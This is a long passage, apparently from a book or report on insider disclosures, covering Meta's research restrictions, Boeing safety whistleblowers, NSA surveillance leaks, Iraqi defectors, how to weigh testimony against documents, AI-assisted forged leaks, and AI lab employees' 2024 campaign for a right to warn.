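Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, first tried to change the company from inside. On 5 October 2021, hours after Zuckerberg publicly defended Meta against Haugen's testimony, Béjar emailed him about a "critical gap" in how the company approached harm. He cited internal research that found high rates of bullying and negative comparison. Almost five years later, lawyers showed the email in court at the states' trial (MLex, 2026). It was direct evidence that somebody had warned Zuckerberg, but not of how common the harm was.

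Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. A month later she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had developed censorship tools for the Chinese government. Meta called her claims false. It also obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting the book, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a present or former employee to criticise the company.

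In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers, several of whom had worked on virtual reality headsets, accused the company of suppressing evidence of harm to children. They gave sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. Much of their complaint concerned how Meta had changed its research after Haugen's leak.

### Research after the leak

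On 15 September 2021, the day after the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls, Zuckerberg asked his senior executives whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such things and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". The email became public in early 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit, even though its subject line included "privileged and confidential".

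Zuckerberg's executives did not want to stop researching social issues. Javier Olivan called the research "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to areas with a clear connection to the company's products. Guy Rosen listed options ranging from centralising sensitive research, so that fewer people could see it, to disbanding the teams. They recommended centralising it, according to Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a reprint of an article from The Verge.

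Four whistleblowers say that about six weeks after the leak, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, politics and harassment (Silberling 2025, *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*). Meta explained internally that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of doing and sharing such research. Jason Sattizahn told senators that from then on, lawyers reviewed and edited the results of nearly every report he published (Sattizahn 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). He says they rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data.

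In an interview in Germany, a family described sexual harm to a child under 13 in virtual reality. The researchers say Meta had the record erased. A spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this, but said any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. The researchers reply that the law did not require deletion, because they had not interviewed the child or collected identifying details, and the mother had consented.

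Meta says that its lawyers only advise and never edit results, that the new rules were meant to make research more accurate, and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage (2025) answers in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that approval does not mean a study took place. Meta approved her own project on checking users' ages but never carried it out.

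The researchers' account of the lawyers' conduct remains contested. But Zuckerberg's email and the internal explanation came from the company itself, and they make it very likely that Meta imposed the restrictions partly because it feared another leak. If the court filings are correct that Meta abandoned Project Mercury before Haugen had leaked anything, it also had other reasons. Research did not stop, since the whistleblowers themselves carried out many of the studies that Meta cites in its defence.

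Restrictions of this kind protect a company more than secrecy alone does. A court can order Meta to hand over a hidden study, but there is nothing to hand over if nobody was allowed to do the study. Savage says that after lawyers stopped her from studying harm to children directly, she looked for evidence in customers' app reviews, which anyone outside Meta could also read.

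## Boeing employees and aircraft safety

Air crashes become known without help from insiders, and wreckage and flight recorders often show investigators what failed. Insiders in the aircraft industry can therefore help most before an accident, by describing a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Several employees of Boeing and its suppliers tried to do this. Most of them became widely known only after an accident, and some of the best-known warnings were about a different fault from the one that caused the accident.

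### The software behind two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both planes were new Boeing 737 Max jets, and all 346 people on board died.

The Max had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the side of the plane showed that it was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the plane was flying normally. On the Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times as the pilots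 tried to counter it.

Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not have to share this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and did not. It also kept delivering the Max after learning that most of the fleet lacked a working alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed.

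### Who had raised concerns

The engineers who came closest to predicting the crashes kept their concerns inside the company. According to the House committee, they asked in June 2016 how a faulty sensor would affect MCAS and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to address them properly. One person who raised concerns that year was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf, but he did not report them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that November, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

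Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who studied past crashes, had argued for a different safety feature, synthetic airspeed, which calculates a plane's speed from other data and can expose a faulty sensor. His group proposed adding it around 2014. According to his later complaint, described in *Boeing whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019), managers rejected it three times because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the Max without simulator training. Ewbank left in protest in 2015. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) quotes him as saying his manager told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

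Ewbank returned to Boeing in November 2018 and filed an internal ethics complaint on 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash. When he proposed synthetic airspeed in 2014, MCAS needed two different kinds of sensor reading to activate and could not push the nose down as far as it could on the crashed planes, so his proposal was not a warning about the later version. Boeing made MCAS depend on a single sensor in March 2016, after Ewbank had left. He wrote that nobody could say for certain that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes, though two former colleagues thought it probably would have. Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the Max, said that synthetic airspeed had not been ready to install and that safety had been "paramount". Ewbank's complaint is therefore better evidence of how managers weighed cost against safety than of anyone foreseeing the crashes.

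Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to warn that workers were exhausted and 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, and he recommended temporarily stopping the production line. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule. When they met in July, Pierson said the military would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early in August.

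After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, then to its lawyers, and on 19 February 2019 to every member of its board. He asked the board to share his concerns with the FAA and with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The board did not reply, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. Pierson and his lawyers then sent seven letters to federal agencies. The FAA interviewed him only after a public hearing in December 2019, where he testified and members of Congress questioned the agency's head about the delay.

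Pierson had not known about the faults in MCAS, and the House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. Those problems were already public. In early September 2018, seven weeks before the Lion Air crash, the *Seattle Times* reported that the Renton factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule, and quoted a worker who called it "total chaos". Boeing did not slow production, so publicity without an accident had little effect. Pierson was willing to write to almost anyone about the production problems, but the engineers who understood the danger of MCAS had not gone outside the company.

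### Messages obtained after the crashes

The House committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The most damaging records included 2016 messages in which Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, described MCAS behaving aggressively in simulator sessions. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, the month before the second crash, but did not give them to the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, until October. The FAA's head demanded an explanation. BloombergQuint's *Boeing Pilot Expressed Worries About 737 Max Safety in 2016* reported that Boeing had withheld the messages from the FAA because of the criminal investigation. Forkner's lawyer said that the simulator had been faulty and that Forkner believed the plane was safe. Boeing admitted in a 2021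 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

*‘Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys’* (Johnsson and Beene, 2020) reported on more internal messages, which Boeing released in January 2020. The title comes from an employee's description of the Max in April 2017. In 2018, two employees agreed that they would not put their families on a plane whose pilots had trained on a Max simulator. They were discussing faults in the simulators, not MCAS, and Boeing said that the simulators now worked well. In a more directly relevant message, from June 2017, Forkner mocked Lion Air, which later suffered the first crash, because it might want its pilots to train on a simulator.

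Almost all of this material existed before October 2018, and any of the employees in these conversations could have shown it to a reporter or an FAA engineer. It became public because investigators with legal powers were examining two crashes.

### The door plug and the anonymous comment

On 5 January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Fortune (2024) reported that by 9 January investigators were asking whether the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards had been missing.

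About a week later, someone claiming to work at Boeing posted a long comment below an article on Leeham News, an aviation industry site. Emptywheel (2024) published a screenshot with the date 16 January in its file name. The commenter described two systems at the factory, an official build record and a separate log of messages about unfinished work, and said that Boeing's own records explained the accident. Readers copied the text to other sites, including a MetaFilter thread titled *You can think of it sort of like a idiots version of Slack*.

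The NTSB published a preliminary report on 6 February. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, followed in June 2025.

| Point | Anonymous comment | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Bolts | Four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane | Confirmed. The plug lacked the damage that bolts would have caused, and a factory photograph showed three of the four locations empty |
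| Reason for opening the plug | Repairs to damaged rivets, and a pressure seal that needed replacing | Repairs to five rivets |
| Missing paperwork | Nobody created a "removal" record, so no inspection of the plug followed | Confirmed |
| End of the work | Boeing closed the message log on 19 September 2023 with no mention of the bolts | Workers closed the plug that evening without the bolts |
| Explanation | Staff treated "opening" the plug as different from "removing" it | Inadequate training, guidance and oversight by Boeing, and ineffective FAA oversight |

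The closest match is an entry in the message log. In a copy of the comment posted in a pilots' forum thread, *Boeing internal whistleblower RE: MAX DOOR*, the commenter recalled an entry requiring staff to write a removal record if they removed the door. The NTSB later quoted an entry from 17 September 2023: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." The commenter had almost certainly read the log or spoken to someone who had.

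The comment was less reliable as an explanation. The NTSB could not establish who had opened or closed the plug, or why nobody had recorded the work. None of the employees who gave statements said they knew, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. The worker with the most experience in this task had been on leave. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had also caused problems for at least ten years, so a single misunderstanding about the word "removal" seems an inadequate explanation.

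The comment gave the public a mostly correct account three weeks before the preliminary report. It probably changed little in the investigation, because the NTSB already suspected that the bolts were missing and could obtain the same records. A warning in September 2023 would have been far more useful. Boeing employees had the evidence then, in a photograph of the plug without its bolts that they shared by text message on the evening it was closed. They were discussing how to put the cabin interior back, and apparently nobody noticed that the bolts were missing.

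### The 787 and the suppliers

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until 2017. He alleged that workers had fitted defective parts to planes and left sharp metal shavings near wiring for the flight controls. He also said that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems had failed in one set of tests. In 2017 the FAA found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and ordered Boeing to clear shavings from planes before delivery. Boeing said that the shavings did not endanger flights, and that it had found some faulty oxygen bottles itself and kept them off its planes. No one has proved that the missing parts ended up on aircraft.

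Barnett also accused Boeing of retaliating against him, which it denied. The Labor Department dismissed his complaint, and he was giving evidence in his appeal when he died in Charleston in March 2024. The county coroner and the police concluded that he had died by suicide.

In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, said publicly that workers had forced sections of the 787's fuselage together and left gaps that could weaken the structure over thousands of flights. Boeing had already acknowledged a problem with gaps, and had stopped most 787 deliveries between late 2020 and August 2022 while it dealt with this and other defects. But it denied that the planes were unsafe, saying that it had found no sign of fatigue in inspections of hundreds of older planes or in a test simulating 165,000 flights. The FAA investigated Salehpour's claims, but nobody has publicly shown that the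 gaps shorten a 787's life.

Joshua Dean was a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for the 737. He said that in October 2022 he had reported wrongly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, a wall that helps keep air in the cabin, and that managers had ignored him. Spirit dismissed him in April 2023 for missing a different defect. That August, Boeing and Spirit publicly acknowledged the faulty holes, which Boeing said were not an immediate danger to flights. The FAA later told Dean that an approved safety programme had dealt with his allegations appropriately, but gave no details. It remained unproved that Spirit had concealed the fault or dismissed him for reporting it.

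Dean died in hospital on 30 April 2024, aged 45. He had pneumonia, influenza B and MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists common antibiotics. No authority has reported evidence of foul play. Of these insiders, he came closest to giving a specific warning about a real defect before anyone was hurt. The companies disclosed the defect without an accident, though it's unclear whether his report prompted them to.

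### What changed after the blowout

By mid-2024 the FAA had received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing that year, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Employees had new reasons to think that someone would listen, and Boeing itself was urging them to report problems. These changes help explain the increase, since Boeing's factories can't have become ten times more dangerous in a few months. That spring, a worker noticed that colleagues had apparently signed off tests on the 787 without doing them. The worker told a manager, and Boeing informed the FAA.

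The FAA also audited Boeing's production process for six weeks after the blowout, and Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. The agency limited 737 production to 38 planes a month and did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a plane that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Representatives had described this kind of pressure in the 2016 survey. In December 2025 Boeing bought most of Spirit and took over production of the 737's fuselage. A law passed in 2020, after the Max crashes, had extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

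Earlier warnings get more attention after an accident, whether or not they were about its cause. Pierson's letter to the board in February 2019 went unanswered, but by December members of Congress were demanding to know why the FAA had not interviewed him. Barnett's allegations reached a national newspaper a month after the second Max crash, more than two years after he had complained to the government. Warnings about planes that never crashed rarely get this much attention, so these cases can't show how often worried employees turn out to be right. With 126 reports in a few months, the FAA had to judge which ones described a real danger before another accident happened.

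## Documents and testimony as grounds for belief

The FAA could check the 126 reports about Boeing by sending inspectors to the factories. Most people who hear an insider's claim cannot do that, and must judge it by what the insider says and any records that come with it.

Records are best at showing what an organisation knew and when. A dated email doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and its author probably never expected a stranger to read it. But some records are forged, and even an authentic one can mislead. The Soviet government's 1990 paper denying that it had biological weapons was authentic but false. Leaked files are also a selection, because insiders copy what they can reach and may miss the reply that put a memo in context.

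Witnesses can fill gaps in the records by explaining an abbreviation, describing what a manager meant or answering follow-up questions. The inspectors at Vladimir Pasechnik's old institute understood what its mills were for because he had told them. But memory is less reliable than a dated document. Zhores Medvedev put the Kyshtym explosion in the wrong year, and Ken Alibek misdated the Western protest to Moscow by several months. Both were right about the event itself, so a wrong date is a poor reason to reject a witness. Motive is harder to assess, because people who want asylum, money or revenge may invent a story or tell a true one.

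### The technician, the mathematician and the leaked order

In January 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, rang the doorbell of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. The *New York Times* had recently reported that the NSA was spying inside the United States, and according to EFF's obituary of Klein, he realised that he had seen how it was done. In the AT&T building where he had worked, a splitter copied all the internet traffic passing through it, sending one copy on to its destination and the other to Room 641A, which only workers with NSA clearance could enter.

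In *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*, Cohn, EFF's legal director when Klein came forward, writes that EFF had heard stories like his from people in the industry, but none of them would go on the record or provide documents. Klein gave his name and brought over a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables. Telecommunications experts told EFF that the arrangement was a reasonable way to tap the network. Cohn believed she now had proof in a form a court would accept.

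In *Shubert et al v. Bush et al* (2015), Judge Jeffrey White of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Klein, who had no clearance and had never worked inside the room, could "only speculate" about what data went through it, who processed the data and why. The plaintiffs' expert had relied entirely on Klein, so his opinion added no independent evidence. After reading classified evidence, White also said that the plaintiffs' version of how the NSA's system worked was "substantially inaccurate", but he did not say which parts were wrong. In 2019 he ruled that the AT&T documents were hearsay because they had not been made at about the time of the events they described. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2021) upheld that decision.

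By then the government had acknowledged that it collected some communications as they crossed the internet's main cables, and that it compelled the companies running those cables to help. That acknowledgment supports the core of Klein's account, which he gave seven years before Snowden's leak, but it does not establish how much traffic the NSA copied at that building or what it kept.

William Binney, a mathematician who worked at the NSA for 32 years before resigning in late 2001, according to Kelly (2013) in *Latest Glenn Greenwald Scoop Vindicates One Of The Original NSA Whistleblowers*, had no files to show the public. By April 2012 he was saying publicly that a programme called Stellar Wind collected Americans' phone calls and emails, as Common Dreams' *NSA Domestic Spying Continues Under Obama* (2012) reported. He and two former colleagues, Thomas Drake and J. Kirk Wiebe, also gave declarations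 in EFF's lawsuit. All three, EFF noted, had been targets of a leak investigation, so sceptics had a reason to suspect a grudge. The greater weakness in Binney's testimony was that he had left within months of the programme's start and could have had little direct knowledge of its later years.

Two court cases with similar names show how much a leaked record could add. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the law behind PRISM, because they feared that the government was intercepting their conversations with people abroad. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this fear was "highly speculative" and that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning the concrete injury a person needs in order to sue. Their argument assumed that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to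 do it, get a secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own messages. They had no evidence that any of this had happened. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting them. The Court rejected this because a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit.

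Just over three months later the *Guardian* published Snowden's copy of the Verizon order. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within a week. The appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that the plaintiffs "need not speculate", because the government's own orders showed that it was collecting their call records.

The cases differ in what the plaintiffs had to show. Section 702 allows surveillance of selected foreigners, so the earlier plaintiffs had to show that the government had chosen people they talked to. The telephone programme, under Section 215, took the records of all a company's customers, so the ACLU needed only one order to show that it was included. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought a case closer to Amnesty's, challenging the NSA's collection from internet cables under Section 702. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth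 Circuit (2021) noted that it had earlier found Wikimedia's claim of injury sufficient for the case to continue. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says State Secrets Privilege Means NSA Can Avoid Wikimedia Foundation's* (2021) credits Snowden with providing solid evidence for that claim, but Wikimedia still lost when the government invoked state secrets.

Even the Verizon order proved only what was written in it. It named Verizon Business Network Services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Does the Latest Court Ruling on NSA Telephone Metadata Program Mean?*, an appeals court found the evidence insufficient when customers of a sister company, Verizon Wireless, sued. The government had admitted that the order was genuine, but it made no such admission about a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden had leaked. In the US District Court for the Northern District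 of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment and Denying Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion* (2019), Judge White refused to rely on that report, even though Snowden had supplied a declaration to support it. A newspaper reader isn't bound by the same rule, and can reasonably believe that the draft is genuine while accepting that a judge could not use it.

### Hussein Kamel and Curveball

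Iraq produced one defector whose flight led inspectors to a huge collection of records and one informant who made up his story. The defector, General Hussein Kamel, was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the country's weapons programmes. United Nations inspectors were already suspicious when he fled to Jordan in August 1995, because they had learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July Iraq had admitted making germ agents but denied putting them into weapons.

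Within two weeks of Kamel's defection, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Officials also led inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where crates held more than half a million pages on Iraq's weapons programmes, and blamed him for hiding the files. Presumably they expected him to reveal much of the contents anyway. The records gave inspectors names, dates and suppliers to check, but Iraq had controlled what went into the crates, and they found gaps.

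Kamel told the inspectors in Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. American officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid things, but they rarely mentioned this part of his testimony. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles, and the American-led survey team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had done much of this in secret and kept poor records. Kamel's word was therefore better evidence of what had happened to the weapons than the crates, which could prove that Iraq had once had a weapons programme.

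Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was producing germ weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that an accident had killed a dozen people. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on his interviews, although the Germans did not let the Americans question him directly. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account.

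Curveball's account included details that could be checked, and some proved false. He said trucks drove through a building at a particular site, but satellite images showed a wall blocking their route. Analysts suggested that the wall might be an Iraqi deception. After the invasion, investigators learned that he had lost his job at the site in 1995, years before the accident he claimed to have witnessed there. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

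Kamel had run Iraq's weapons programmes and Curveball had been a junior engineer, yet Western governments gave more weight to Curveball on the main question in 2003, whether Iraq still had hidden weapons, because he told them what they already believed. Analysts who were sure the weapons existed could explain away both the wall that contradicted Curveball's account and Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone.

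### Alibek's missiles

Most insiders fall somewhere between Kamel, who was unusually well placed, and Curveball, whose account was false, and even a reliable witness may make a doubtful claim. American visitors to Stepnogorsk in 1995 saw a production plant much like the one Alibek had described. Alibek also claimed there was a plan to arm intercontinental missiles with germs, but Milton Leitenberg, an American historian of biological weapons, found that this claim was absent from Alibek's debriefings by American officials.

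This omission matters because the officials would have had every reason to ask about germ weapons aimed at American cities, and Alibek every reason to tell them. It does not prove that he invented the plan, since debriefing notes can be incomplete. Zaikov also conceded in his letter to Gorbachev that the Soviet military had the means to use its germ weapons, though he did not confirm this plan. The missile claim is best treated as unproved, but rejecting the rest of Alibek's account because of it would be a mistake. Inspectors, other defectors and Soviet papers support much of what he said about the network.

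### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone claims that a company has hidden a dangerous accident, and before seeing any evidence you give the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. You update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

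If an employee is four times as likely to testify when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. If the evidence is internal records instead, they might surface for 30 per cent of true claims, while forgers might produce equally convincing ones for 1 per cent of false claims. The ratio is then 30, the odds are 30 to 9, and the probability is about 77 per cent. If forgery becomes easy and that 1 per cent rises to 6 per cent, the ratio falls to 5 and the probability to about 36 per cent. Readers who can't tell genuine records from forgeries then have to trust them less, even though the genuine records are as accurate as before.

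| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Testimony | 4 | 31% |
| Records that are hard to forge | 30 | 77% |
| Records that are easy to forge | 5 | 36% |
| Records that are easy to forge, plus testimony from an independent witness | 5 × 4 = 20 | 69% |

The last row shows that a witness can restore much of the value that records lose when they become easy to forge. But the two ratios can be multiplied only if the witness is independent, because testimony from the person who forged the records adds no evidence.

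### Forged disclosures

People forged records long before AI. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that papers about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a minister who left office in 1989. In 2004 the American programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on President George W. Bush's military service based on forged documents. Before the French election of 2017, Russian military intelligence mixed fake emails with genuine ones from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, so that the genuine emails made the fakes more believable.

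AI has reduced the work involved in faking a leak. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at a large food-delivery company and accused it of giving drivers a "desperation score" and withholding the best-paid orders from those who would accept anything. The post received 86,000 upvotes. The journalist Casey Newton contacted the user, and describes what followed in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

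The supposed engineer first sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge, and the next day an 18-page technical report marked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas. Newton admits that the report fooled him at first. He had always considered such documents fairly credible because they took so long to make. But this one also supported the post's other accusations, including some about dealing with regulators that didn't belong in a paper on software. The source also replied "Not really" when Newton asked for current or former colleagues who could help explain the report.

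Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google puts in images made by its own AI. According to Gemini's check, Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for the source's name and a LinkedIn profile, the man said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also found mistakes in the report. He said companies run narrow experiments and write them up separately, rather than setting out sinister plans in a single document. The Verge had also received a suspicious badge, which said "Uber Eats" instead of "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*. Jones (2026) writes in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had already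 lent the story credibility.

Finding a watermark was lucky, because a forger who used a tool without one would have passed that test. A better forger could also have corrected the badge and cut the report down to one subject. Producing a real person with a work history and colleagues who remembered him would have been much harder. This is a problem for honest insiders, many of whom refuse to identify themselves, as the hoaxer did, because they have jobs to lose. Because forgery is now easy, guilty companies can also dismiss an authentic memo as the work of a chatbot.

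### Checking a claim

It helps to separate what an insider's job allowed him or her to see from the rest of the claim. Klein saw the splitter but not the equipment in the locked room. Alibek could describe Biopreparat as it was up to 1992, but he could no longer see the work when he suggested in the late 1990s that Russian scientists might have combined smallpox with Ebola. A good witness will usually say which parts of an account are inference.

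Detail is useful only if someone can check it and a liar could not easily have looked it up. Curveball's false account was detailed, and the fake delivery report had pages of equations. The anonymous comment about Boeing's door plug was more convincing because it described an entry in an internal log that investigators later published. Small facts, such as a room number or the name of a form, are often better evidence than a dramatic accusation because few outsiders would think to invent them.

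Corroboration has to come from an independent source. Powell told the Security Council that three other sources supported the story of the mobile laboratories, but American military intelligence had labelled one of them a fabricator in 2002, and the warning had not reached the people preparing the speech. Several sources may be repeating the same rumour, so it helps to find out how each one knows. Records held by a third party are especially valuable. Iraq could remove papers from the crates at the chicken farm, but the foreign companies that had supplied its growth medium had their own sales records.

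A denial by the accused is weak evidence of whether an allegation is true. DoorDash's chief executive wrote of the Reddit post, "This is not DoorDash", and no genuine evidence contradicted him. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." The Verizon order, published less than three months later, proved him wrong.

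The claims that the accused leave undisputed are often more informative than their denials. Facebook disputed what its leaked slides meant, but not that they were real. OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged a disputed clause in the company's exit contracts after reporters revealed it in 2024. A denial may also depend on an unusual definition. When the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, denied domestic spying to Congress in 2012, the former NSA official William Binney suggested that the agency might not count a message as "intercepted" until somebody looked at it. The obvious follow-up question was whether the NSA had stored messages that nobody had looked at.

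## The 2024 letters from AI lab staff on a right to warn

In 2024, employees of frontier AI labs argued publicly that their contracts and gaps in the law discouraged them from raising concerns, particularly about dangers that involved no illegal activity.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation. Congress has passed separate laws for some industries, including railways, food and aircraft manufacturing, but as of 2024 it had passed none for AI. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, so their staff relied mainly on a state statute, Labor Code section 1102.5. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research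 institute LawAI, the statute's most important gap is that it does not protect employees who report serious risks to public safety when no law has been broken.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with an invented case. A company's safety tests show that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a criminal law broad enough to apply. But an employee fired for taking the results to a government agency beforehand would be unlikely to have any legal remedy. American law set hardly any safety standards for AI models, whereas a Boeing worker could point to a federal standard that the factory had missed.

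Other protections had similar limits. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Courts in many states forbid dismissals that offend "public policy", but employees can't easily predict whether a court will apply that rule to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, notes that whistleblower laws in many places focus on violations of the law and generally protect public employees better than private ones.

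### OpenAI's exit contracts

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and so gave up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, news outlets estimated the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

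On 17 May Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement in Vox. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The ban covered criticism based on public facts. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

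Employees had little warning of these terms. Their earlier paperwork mentioned a "general release", which normally means a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader might not have expected a lifelong ban on criticism. The secrecy clause then hid the terms from later recruits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that until Kokotajlo, "everyone signed, and then they could not talk about it". Kokotajlo had not signed, so he was free to discuss the agreement.

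Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the day after Piper's article. He promised that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. On 22 May Vox published internal documents that cast doubt on his account. They included incorporation papers, signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, that allowed the company to take back equity. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed similar documents. Vox had obtained hundreds of pages, and found two cases in which departing employees had only seven days to accept the terms.

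Altman's signature proves that he approved the company's power to take back equity, but not that he had read the clause or knew how staff were using it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that one of them disputed Altman's account in a court declaration. The declaration is one person's testimony. The signed papers are better evidence, and they make it hard to treat the clause as a mistake by junior staff, even if Altman had forgotten it.

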